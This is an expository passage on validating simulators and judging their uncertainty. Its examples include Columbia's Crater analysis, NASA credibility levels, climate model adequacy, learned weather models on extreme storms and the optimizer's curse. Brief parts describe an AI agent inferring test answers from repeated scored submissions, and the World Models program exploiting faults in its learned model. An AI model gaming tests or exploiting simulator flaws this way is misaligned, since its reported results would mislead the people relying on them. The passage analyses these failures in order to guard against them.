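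At the tested pressures, the thin layer of slow air along the tunnel wall also flows smoothly, but nobody knows whether it will be turbulent at 20 MPa. The engineers sensibly allow for this by letting the tunnel's effective radius range from 0.13 to 0.14 metres. But all three errors come from tests with smooth flow, so the line through them can't account for mistakes the simulator makes only in turbulence. Even if we count only smooth-flow errors, the chance of dropping below 80 kelvin could be as high as 25%.

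The method also requires tests that measure the quantity being predicted on the system in question. Engineers can't use measured errors in temperature to set an allowance for errors in thrust, or tests of separate components to set one for the assembled machine. Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge both limits. They add that some errors are hard even to list, such as those from damage or misuse that nobody thought to simulate. A straight line is reasonable for extrapolating a short way beyond the data under the same physics, but farther out the choice of curve affects the result more than the calculations do.

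### Why the prediction should come before the measurement

A measured error is only useful if the people running the simulator did not know the measured response beforehand. Roy and Oberkampf recommend blind comparisons, in which the experimenters hand over all the inputs the simulator needs but hold back the measured response. An analyst has many defensible choices to make, such as how finely to divide the geometry or which value to use for a doubtful input. One who already knows the response tends to keep adjusting these choices while the results disagree with it and stop when they agree. The simulation is then partly fitted to the measurement, and the recorded error is too small. For the same reason, the corrected robot simulator's close match with the runs used to correct it was a poor guide to how well it performed on new designs.

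In the handbook for its simulation standard, NASA (2026) likewise advises engineers to decide what counts as good agreement before the tests begin. Otherwise the results can influence what they accept, especially when money or time is short.

A blind test is harder to arrange for an AI agent than for a visiting analyst. The published measurement may be in the language model's training data, or the agent may find it in a project folder. An agent that can submit a hundred versions of a simulator and see their scores will also gradually learn the answer from them. A clean test needs measurements that are new or inaccessible to the agent, and a count of the agent's attempts.

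Some fields turn blind comparison into a contest. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, has asked teams to predict how metal parts will tear before seeing the test results. If teams also state ranges, organisers can check calibration as well as accuracy. If a team gives 90% ranges for 20 separate measurements, about 18 should contain the result. If only 12 do, the team is almost certainly overconfident. Twenty teams predicting one measurement would provide much weaker evidence, because a single odd specimen could make all of them miss. Organisers also need to check how wide the ranges are, because a very wide range will contain almost any result.

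### The foam strike on *Columbia*

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers at NASA and its contractors handled a case far outside their tests. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. To estimate the damage, analysts at Boeing used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Crater was based on a 1966 equation for tiny meteoroids, and engineers normally used it on launch day to judge the danger from small pieces of ice.

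| Input to Crater | Validated range | Foam in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Three of these four inputs were within limits, but the diameter was three times too large. The tests had used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches against single tiles, and the foam in the analysis measured 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Nobody had tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle.

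Crater predicted that the foam had gone all the way through the tiles. If so, hot gas could reach the aluminium frame during the return to Earth. The engineers discounted the result for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so they regarded it as conservative. The formula also left out a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the real damage would be milder and that the foam had not penetrated the shuttle's skin.

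The second reason was about physics and had some merit. In the first, the engineers extrapolated far beyond the data by assuming that an error measured on tiny projectiles would keep its direction for a block 400 times larger. Roy and Oberkampf extrapolate error in a similar way with the nozzle, but they widen the uncertainty, which the engineers did not do. Crater had been conservative inside its validation domain, but the Board found that its precision outside that domain was unknown, so the true damage might have been milder or worse than predicted.

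Investigators traced the loss of the shuttle to a hole in the leading edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon, not tile. For that part the analysts had a similar formula, tested in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It implied that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would break through, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. But they judged that the edge would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uneasy about this reasoning, but nobody ran another analysis, and mission managers never received a full account of the assumptions.

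Pictures of the wing in orbit could have served as a rough test of Crater's result. Engineers asked for them, but managers ultimately declined to request them. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. An agent that had the formula but didn't know about such doubts would have had even less reason to stop. But it could have compared the foam's diameter with the validated limit in a fraction of a second, and a rule that blocks or flags runs beyond that limit is easy to write.

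### NASA's credibility levels

The standard that NASA developed after the accident makes this comparison part of a wider review. In the 2024 version, engineers rate a simulator on five factors when they release it, including verification, validation and the quality of the data behind it. They rate each set of results on six more, including how well the planned use matches earlier uses and how thoroughly they described the uncertainty. NASA illustrates the ratings with levels from 0 to 4. The table summarizes the two factors that matter most for coverage.

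| Level | Validation of the simulator | Match between planned and earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agrees with the real system in its real environment, over the full operating range and for all outputs | Inside the validation domain and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | Agrees with the real system in a representative environment, over much of the range and for all important outputs | Inside the domain of verification, with minor differences |
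| 2 | Agrees with a representative system at points within the range, for some important outputs | Inside the simulator's limits, with moderate differences |
| 1 | Rests on a sound concept that fits a clearly stated problem | Right type and purpose, but a first or substantially different use |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

The foam analysis could have scored no higher than 1 in the last column because the diameter was outside Crater's limits, and that low score would have given the mission managers the warning they needed.

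Critics can fairly object that such a scale rates the process behind a simulation rather than its accuracy, so well-documented work with several reviews can still give a wrong answer. NASA concedes part of this in the standard, which states that nobody can assess credibility directly and that users should avoid combining the factor scores. If the scores were averaged, high marks for documentation would offset low marks for missing experiments.

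Two details strengthen the objection. A planned use can reach level 3 while lying outside the validation domain, as long as engineers have verified the program for those conditions. Each project also defines in advance what "agrees" means, and the minimum requirement is that the uncertainty ranges of simulation and measurement overlap. A less certain simulator meets that minimum more easily. For example, a prediction of 100 ± 40 agrees with a measurement of 65 ± 5 because the two ranges overlap.

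But an accuracy figure alone would not have helped with Crater, because its reassuring record was on small debris and the mistake was applying that record to something else. Checking whether the planned use matches earlier use is a question about process, and it tells an engineer whether the accuracy figure applies at all. An agent can use the levels to reject a use or demand more tests, but it then needs a measured error, in the units of the decision, to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To find out how useful the levels are beyond that, somebody would have to compare the ratings of many past simulations with their errors in later tests.

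### Learned models and permitted uses

NASA's handbook extends the scheme to simulators that a computer has learned from data. NASA treats them much like other statistical models. Engineers should document where the training data came from and how they built the model, and should test it on data that played no part in training. The handbook also recommends evidence on four points:

- The data suffice to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs.
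- They cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
- Somebody has looked for coincidental patterns that the model may have picked up.
- The data are not so clean that the model will fail on noisy real inputs.

This is good advice, but some of it is hard to follow. Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so a strict reading of the first point would rule many of them out. Outsiders also struggle to check that test data is independent. NASA notes that even developers who publish a model's parameters often keep the training data private, which may make the model impossible to evaluate. A user of such a model can't define its validation domain with confidence, because a test case that seems new may have been in the training set.

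The guidance fits less well when an agent operates the simulator. NASA wants engineers to consider how automating part of the work with AI affects credibility, but its handbook largely excludes generative AI tools such as chatbots. An agent takes over the analyst's judgement about whether to use a simulator at all, and a rating of the simulator does not cover that judgement.

A simpler part of the handbook may be more useful to agents. NASA distinguishes five statements about use:

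1. The intended use is what the developers build the simulator for.
2. The permissible use is what they formally allow after testing it.
3. The proposed use is what somebody now wants to do with it.
4. The accepted use is what a review approves after comparing the proposal with the permission.
5. The actual use is what the simulator ends up being used for.

If a proposal goes beyond the permissible use, the engineers must either narrow it or knowingly accept the risk. An agent could make this check before every run if the developers write the permissible use as explicit ranges and conditions. It should repeat the check on the final design, because a search that begins inside the limits can end outside them. When a prediction beyond the domain later proves correct, NASA lets engineers extend the domain. They should also count the predictions that fail, because otherwise they will extend the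 domain on the basis of lucky guesses.

### From graduation day to a bomb threat

People sometimes extend their trust in a simulator without measuring how far a new case is from past tests. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent 16 months building a simulator with a university's emergency planners. The planners rejected the first version, which simulated how rumours spread online during a lockdown, because they had no way to check it against real behaviour. The team switched to simulating the university's graduation ceremony, held every year in a stadium where anyone can watch the crowd leave.

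The researchers watched the ceremony in May 2025 and discovered that they had left the students' families, who made up more than half of the crowd, out of the simulation. Many students went to find their relatives afterwards, which caused the worst congestion. The final version simulated about 13,000 people. A language model determined what each one did and said, and a set of rules moved them through the stadium. In June the planners compared an ordinary exit in the simulator with what they knew from experience. The simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real one had.

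One planner said this gave them "some baseline trust", and the planners went on to simulate severe weather and bomb threats. In the weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the north-western corner cut by 23% the time it took for 80% of the crowd to leave, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. The planners adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different emergencies. The extra exit went to a feasibility review.

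Li and colleagues call this extension of trust from routine to novel scenarios a "trust bootstrap", and see it as a way to make simulations useful where direct validation is impossible. In the engineers' terms, the validation domain contained only one kind of event, a calm departure, while the application domain contained frightened people. The researchers had also redesigned the simulator after watching the same ceremony, so the test was not blind. They acknowledge that they never observed behaviour under a real threat, and that fear and authority may change how people coordinate.

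Some of the trust was reasonable, because the aisles and exits are the same in a bomb threat and the ranking of exits may still be correct even if every predicted time is wrong. But the north-western exit helped because it was close to where students and families collided. If people under threat run for the nearest gate instead of looking for their parents, congestion may form elsewhere and that exit may help less. The finding about coordinators depends even more on behaviour, because it assumes that frightened people respond to directions the way the language model simulated.

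The planners used the simulator mainly to discuss procedures and train volunteers, a modest and easily reversed use. An agent that treated the matching 20 minutes as validation for emergencies could do more harm, for example by closing one exit to staff another. It would first need evidence about what changes in an emergency. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether the training alters what coordinators do in drills. A drill won't reproduce real fear, but it would test how people respond to instructions, which a calm graduation day hardly tests.

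## What climate science does when predictions cannot be checked in time

The planners who simulated a bomb threat could check the simulation of an ordinary exit against their own experience, but they will probably never see a real crowd respond to a bomb threat, which is what they most want to predict. Climate scientists have the same problem on a larger scale. Governments have to make decisions now that depend on conditions in 2100, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to help them.

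### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) sorts prediction tasks by whether the predictions can be scored. In a weather-like task, one forecasting system makes many predictions and the outcomes soon arrive. For example, a weather model that runs every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 forecasts that can be compared with what happened. In a climate-like task, the outcome comes only once, or so late that researchers will have replaced the model by then. The paper's examples include how the euro would respond if Greece left it, and the hottest day of 2099 in an Oxford college.

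An agent can use the same simulator for both kinds of task. Changing a scheduling rule is a weather-like task if the agent sees the effect the next day, while choosing servers that must still cope with demand in ten years is climate-like.

A record of scored forecasts shows where a model stops being useful. Weather models can run a year ahead, but their forecast for a given date next year is less informative than a list of past temperatures on that date.

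Scores also let forecasters turn a simulator's output into a usable probability. Suppose a river floods in 80 of 100 simulated runs, but in past cases where 80% of runs showed a flood, the river flooded only 60% of the time. A forecaster can then put the chance of a flood at 60%. Without such a record, anyone who reports 80% as the chance of a flood is assuming that the simulator's equations are right. Thompson and Smith call the imaginary world in which that assumption holds "model-land".

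Thompson and Smith take their example of a better practice from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. For its 2013 report, climate models produced a range for the global temperature in 2100 that contained 90% of the simulated outcomes. The IPCC's experts judged that the real temperature was only "likely" to fall inside that range, which the IPCC defines as a chance of at least 66%. This raises the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to as much as about a third. The extra probability covers what Thompson and Smith call a Big Surprise, an event that the model cannot produce. Before 2008, for example, many central banks used economic models that contained no financial sector and so could hardly simulate a banking collapse.

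The adjustment rests on expert judgement, which nobody can check in time either. The experts had also worked on the models they were judging. Their estimate is still better than implicitly treating the models as perfect, but it's hard to say by how much. The same problem arises when an agent uses its own judgement to widen a simulator's range, but its developers could test that judgement on similar questions whose answers they know and the agent doesn't.

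Thompson and Smith go too far when they include estimates of model discrepancy among the methods that assume a perfect model. Kennedy and O'Hagan put a discrepancy term in their equation because they assumed the model was imperfect. But the objection is sound in a narrower form, because the analyst still has to assume how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data, and in a climate-like task the prediction lies entirely beyond the data.

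They also suggest that modellers ask whether, with a hundred times the resources, their team would run the current model more often to refine its probabilities or build a better model. A team that would build a better model doesn't really believe the current one's probabilities. An agent can ask itself the same question before it uses its budget on another thousand runs.

### Adequate for which purpose?

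In *Confirmation and adequacy-for-purpose in climate modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that evidence can support the hypothesis that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose. It can't confirm the model as a true description, because every climate model contains assumptions that its makers know to be false. The same model may be adequate for estimating how much the whole planet will warm but inadequate for estimating rainfall in one valley.

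The purpose must include a tolerance before anyone can test whether a model is adequate for it. "Predicting warming" is too vague, but evidence can count for or against a model's adequacy for "predicting global warming by 2100 to within half a degree". Parker later added that adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. A flood model that takes six hours to run may be very accurate, but it is inadequate for someone who has to order an evacuation within one hour.

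On Parker's view, a model's good match with last century's average temperature supports a claim about 2100 only if an inadequate model would probably have failed to match it. If modellers adjusted the parameters until the temperatures agreed, even an inadequate model could match the record, as the line fitted to the simple machine did with its data.

NASA's standard likewise ties validation to an intended use, but engineers can often test a model directly for that use. Climate scientists usually have to infer a model's adequacy from how well it reproduces the processes that matter for the question. Wishful thinking can influence that judgment, and people can easily accept a model as adequate because it is the best one available.

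Thompson and Smith advised a network of humanitarian charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reasonably reliable several days ahead, which gives the charities time to act. For other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect the forecast will sometimes contain almost no relevant information, in which case the charities should decide on social and practical grounds. Advice to ignore a model is useful, and an agent should be able to give it.

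A more realistic model can predict less accurately, because each added process interacts with the others and brings parameters that somebody has to fit. A warning can be more useful than added detail. Smith's forecasting systems display a "purple light" when the model enters conditions that haven't been explored before or its output looks abnormal, to warn users not to interpret the forecast in the usual way.

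### The hawkmoth dispute

In many systems, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until it ruins the forecast, which is known as the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with it by running an ensemble of simulations from slightly different starting points and reporting the spread of the results. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that no comparable remedy exists for small errors in a model's equations, a problem Thompson had named the hawkmoth effect.

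Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let x be the population as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let u = x(1 − x). A forecaster believes that next week's population will be 4u. The true law, in simplified form, is

next week's population = 3.92u + 0.32u².

The two formulas never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. Each column below starts from a population of 0.3 and applies one of the formulas repeatedly.

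| Week | Forecaster's equation | True law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

By week ten the forecaster expects a nearly empty pond, while the real one is a third full. Using an ensemble does not correct this error. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 slightly different starting populations through both laws. The two groups of results overlapped well after two and four weeks, but had almost completely separated after eight. By then the forecaster was giving high probabilities to populations that would not occur. In 2,048 repetitions from other starting points, the week-eight probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as misleading as in the first experiment.

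Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were unsafe to bet on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that used them to set its odds. The gamblers knew no more than the casino, and each bet a tenth of their money on every outcome whose probability fell within a fixed range. Each of the 2,048 simulated casinos started with £1 million. Most went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40.

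Frigg and colleagues use the mathematics of structural stability to extend the argument beyond the fish example. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its paths only a little. Mathematicians have shown that some systems are not stable and cannot be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first argue that it is stable. They acknowledge that they have only plausibility arguments, not a proof, that probability forecasts will go wrong in the way the example suggests.

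*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018) replies that the mathematics does not support such a general warning. Structural stability is a guarantee about every sufficiently similar system, so a single exception breaks it, even if that exception is unusual and produces only a small error. The solar system is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict it very well. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (Goodwin and Winsberg, 2016) had already treated the hawkmoth argument as an analogy and argued that many real models differ from the example in ways that matter.

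Nabergall and colleagues object to the fish pond example on two grounds. First, the stability theorems they discuss cover only systems whose present state determines their past. In the forecaster's equation, populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so the theorems do not apply to it. Second, they reject the claim that the two laws are close. Almost any formula, even one that represents entirely different biology, can be scaled down and added to an equation while keeping the one-week error below 0.005. The example therefore shows that a small error can ruin a forecast, but not how often the errors scientists actually make will do so.

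This second objection is the stronger one, and experience partly supports it. Climate modellers report that most small changes to a model do not greatly alter its results, but Nabergall and colleagues readily give counterexamples. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the European ensemble accurately predicted the landfall, while an American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. The difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that scientists have to examine the evidence case by case.

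Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, answer that these criticisms fail. They maintain that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, errors in its equations limit its ability to give probabilities that people can act on. This is more careful than the 2014 paper's claim that the slightest error compromises a nonlinear model. It leaves open how many useful models are unstable enough for the limit to matter within the forecast period.

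Adding a random error of up to 0.005 every week would also improve the fish pond forecast, though Frigg and colleagues do not do this. Small differences between two populations double every week on average, so for two groups of runs to separate almost completely after eight doublings, each must have started no more than a few thousandths wide. The ensemble therefore allowed for a tiny error in counting the fish and none in the equation. With the weekly error, the real population would stay within the range of the runs, so the forecast would no longer give high confidence to a wrong range, though by week eight it might be too wide to be useful.

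A forecaster who checks the pond every week can measure the equation's error and add the right amount of uncertainty to the forecast. When an agent can't measure the error directly, as in a climate-like task, it can run a second simulator with different equations and see how soon the two diverge. After that point, the spread of runs from either simulator alone is too narrow to act on.

### When models agree because they are related

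If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret because the simulators may not be independent. Research groups around the world have built dozens of climate models, and these groups read the same papers and borrow one another's code. Norway's main climate model, for example, was developed from an American one, and several European models use the same ocean program.

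Models can also share an error without sharing code. They divide the Earth into large cells and give each cell an average height, so simulated mountains can be kilometres lower than the real ones. If 30 models all represent the same mountains as too low, their agreement about rainfall nearby is weak evidence that the rainfall is right.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose n models have errors of equal typical size and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

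n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.1. Adding more models of the same kind can never raise it above 3.3. The formula can't tell scientists what ρ is for a future climate. They can estimate it from the models' errors about today's climate, but errors about the future may be more alike or less.

An agent has the same difficulty if it tests a design in five simulators that all use one physics engine. Their agreement mostly shows that their developers used the engine in similar ways. A simulator written from scratch could provide better evidence, even if it is less accurate by itself.

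Averaging climate models became a practical problem with CMIP6, the generation of models from the sixth round of an international comparison project. Scientists compare models by how much warming each one eventually produces when carbon dioxide doubles, and the CMIP6 values ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged from several kinds of evidence that the real value was very likely between 2 and 5 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. Several models were above 5 °C, and some of those were closely related. Two of the hottest were British models that share a physical core, so a simple average would have counted much of the same physics twice.

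Climate models also simulate the past, so researchers could find reasons to doubt the hot models without waiting until 2100. Warming over the whole twentieth century is a poor test because air pollution cooled the planet during much of that time, and a model that exaggerates both the warming from carbon dioxide and the cooling from pollution can still match the record. The two errors are easier to tell apart after about 1980, when the global effect of pollution changed much less. Many of the hot models warmed too quickly over those decades. When researchers used one American model to simulate the last ice age, the result was also far too cold to fit the geological evidence.

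Climate models that simulated faster warming in recent decades also tended to predict more warming later, so the observed trend indicates which predictions to trust. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska et al., 2020) used this pattern to correct the forecasts, which lowered the middle forecast of further warming by 2090 under high emissions by about 14%. The IPCC's global temperature forecasts likewise combined the models with observed warming and separate evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, rather than counting every model equally.

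The hot models were still useful for other purposes. A model that reaches 2 °C of warming ten years too early may still describe rainfall in a world that is 2 °C warmer fairly well. Researchers can therefore compare models at the same level of warming instead of in the same year, which removes much of the timing error. In Parker's terms, the models were possibly adequate for describing the effects of warming, though not for dating it. Using past warming to correct the projections assumes that past and future warming are linked in the real climate as they are in the models, and related models could share the same error about that link.

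### Learned weather models and extremes they have not seen

Extreme weather falls between the two kinds of task. Forecasts reach at most two weeks ahead, so they can be checked soon, but record heatwaves and very strong cyclones are so rare in any one place that few forecasts of them can be scored. This shortage of scores matters most for learned weather models, which are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, usually the ERA5 dataset. They now beat the best physics-based models on many average scores and need far less computing, but critics doubt that they can predict an event stronger than any in their training data.

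In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of a network called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, including one on all the data and one that excluded every period with a cyclone of category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. They then used both to forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The two versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary global weather, but the one trained only on weaker storms could not accurately forecast the strongest.

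The researchers also trained versions of the model with strong cyclones withheld from only one ocean region. These versions had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, presumably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. An agent therefore can't reliably tell from an event's place or date whether the training data include similar events. The overall score was no guide either, because it hardly changed when the strong storms were removed from the training data.

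*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared five learned systems (versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. The test events were heat, cold and wind that broke the local records from the learned systems' training period. The physics-based model had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast length. The learned systems predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their temperature errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

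Each of the five systems produces a single forecast. Newer learned models produce ensembles, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones whose winds reached at least 64 knots. Each forecast had 49 or 50 runs, covered 15 days and started about 12 hours before the first recorded wind observation. To score a storm's forecast path, the researchers turned the positions in the runs into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position.

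The comparison for 2021 to 2023 covered two models trained only on ERA5. Google DeepMind's GenCast gave better location forecasts than the physics-based ensemble for 68% of the storms that could be scored, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 did so for 58%. The comparison for 2025 covered two operational models with further training on the European centre's more detailed data. The operational GenCast was better for 78% of storms, and a newer DeepMind model called FGN was better for about 90%. FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately.

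Both operational models underestimated peak wind speed in short and medium-range forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The spread of the learned ensembles was not well calibrated either. ERA5 also understates cyclone winds, and the operational models' storms still resembled ERA5's after the extra training, which suggests that part of the weakness came from their training data. Although the winds were too weak, their relation to pressure was close to the real one, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 against −0.88 in the reference data.

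The 90% figure covers 41 of the 53 storms in 2025, because the path score requires at least ten runs from each model to contain the storm. FGN's runs contained it 79% of the time, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble, so excluding missed storms does not seem to inflate FGN's result. But every test began with a cyclone that formed, so the tests would not penalize a model for predicting cyclones on days when none did. Such false alarms would matter to anyone who used the model for warnings.

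These results are compatible because the studies tested different things. A cyclone's path depends largely on winds that blow across thousands of kilometres, and 40 years of data contain many examples of those. Its peak wind depends on processes near its centre that appear only coarsely in the data, which also contain few or no examples of the strongest storms. A storm in 2025 comes after the training data but can still move through large-scale weather similar to what the data contain. The learned models failed when Sun's and Zhang's teams tested them on strength beyond the training data, while Chalumeau's most favourable results concern location. The newer models still err on strength in the same direction as the older ones. Their ensembles are an improvement, but nobody has yet repeated Sun's experiment on them, so it is unclear how they would handle a storm stronger than any in their training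 data.

Coarse training data may also explain why learned models forecast ordinary weather so well. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that very small errors in these models' starting conditions grow far too slowly, so the models lack the butterfly effect. They compared four published versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the effect. Errors in the 1-hour version grew much more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Training on coarse data seems to remove the fast, small-scale motions through which errors spread, while the network still learns their average effect on large-scale weather.

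A learned simulator can therefore become more accurate while behaving less like the real system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing small scales also explain why such models struggle with unprecedented extremes. Until that is known, an agent should check a learned model on the quantity its decision depends on. FGN's record is a good reason to use its forecasts when choosing which stretch of coast to warn. Someone judging whether a roof will survive the same storm needs the peak wind, and should either correct the models' underestimated winds or use a physics-based forecast.

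## Why searching a simulator for the best design selects its errors

An agent looking for the best design scores many candidates in a simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. That score may be high because the design is good or because the simulator overrates it. A simulator can therefore be right on average across all the candidates and still be too optimistic about the winner. Weather forecasting doesn't involve this kind of selection, because a forecaster can't choose which storm arrives.

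### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect, which many statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose each option has a true value v and an estimate e, and the errors average zero for every option. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, rests on one line:

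e(w) − v(w) ≥ e(w) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than w. The last difference is the error for one fixed option, so it averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever put the wrong option first.

The effect grows with the number of options the agent compares. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner is the option with the largest error, which averages 1.5 among 10 options, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. If an agent scored 1,000 equally good designs with errors that had a standard deviation of 5 points, it would report a winner about 16 points better than the average design.

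Real differences between the options reduce the curse. With three options whose true values are one unit apart, and estimation errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is 0.54 too high on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 for this average excess, but a consultant noticed an error in their simulation and they published a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

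### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the errors are normal with variance σ². An option with estimate e then has an expected true value of

μ + h(e − μ), where h = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the mean. The factor h is the share of an option's apparent advantage that is real. If true values and errors vary equally, h is one half, so half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. The table shows averages for designs whose true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3, scored with errors that also have a standard deviation of 3.

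| Designs compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| 100 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.7 |

Searching more designs still helps here, because the winner of 1,000 really is better than the winner of 10. The agent should choose the winner but expect 56.9, not 63.8. If the design has to reach 60 to be useful, it would be worth building at 63.8 but not at 56.9.

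Shrinkage can also change which design to choose when some estimates are less certain than others. For example, a familiar design might score 60 with a typical error of 1, while an unusual one scores 66 with a typical error of 6. Their values of h are 0.9 and 0.2, so the corrected estimates are 59 and 53.2, and the familiar design is the better choice.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a related problem in automated loops that keep every apparent improvement. Suppose a change makes a system worse by 1 point and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is 1.53 points too high on average, so a loss of 1 looks like a gain of 0.53. If most proposed changes are harmful, a loop that accepts every change with a positive score will accept many harmful ones.

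To use the formula, an agent needs values for μ, τ and σ. It can estimate σ by checking a random sample of designs with a better simulator or real tests, then subtract σ² from the variance of the scores to get τ². A poor guess at these values can do harm. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that shrinking towards a fixed prior works best when the prior is right, but goes too far when true effects are larger than the prior predicts.

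### When errors are not simple noise

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Shared errors make the curse milder, because an error common to every design cancels out when the designs are compared.

Rare, large errors make this problem worse. Suppose a simulator is accurate for most designs but overrates one in a thousand by 30 points. An agent that tries 10 designs has a 1% chance of encountering an overrated one. With 1,000 designs the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 the agent will almost certainly find one and choose it. More searching then leads to a worse choice as well as a worse estimate. Shrinkage doesn't help, because a higher score still gives a higher estimate. If true values rarely exceed 60, a score of 85 is far more likely to come from a simulator error than from an exceptionally good design.

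Systematic errors are harder still, because more data does not remove them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a model fits its data almost perfectly but picks a bad design. The design has a single setting, t, between 0 and 1. As t rises, the true outcome climbs in a straight line to 100 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. With unlimited, noiseless data, the best-fitting straight line through the origin has a typical error of only 6 points. But it predicts that t = 1 is the best setting, with an outcome of 99.5, and the real outcome there is 0.

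A common safeguard is to split the data and train two models, one to choose the option and one to evaluate it. That removes the optimism caused by noise, but here both halves would give the same line. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial dataset about matching refugees to cities, in which no matching could produce higher employment than random assignment. A published method still estimated gains of around 60%, while studies of real data had reported 22 to 75%. This does not prove that the gains in those studies were false. After hearing the criticism, one of the research teams established gains with a method that does not rely on a predictive model.

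### Searches that found the weak spots

A search algorithm uses each score to decide where to look next, so one overrated design can lead it to others that are overrated for the same reason. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it is best known from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a program to dodge fireballs entirely inside a learned model of a video game. The program's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. It averaged 2,086 in a nearly deterministic version of the model but only 193 in the actual game, slightly less than random play, because it had found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever shooting. Making the model more random lowered the score inside it to 918 but raised the score in the actual game to 1,092, because the program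 could no longer rely on the fault. Later systems such as Dreamer keep collecting experience in the actual environment and retrain the model on it, so an exploit that fails there becomes training data. This works well if failed attempts are harmless.

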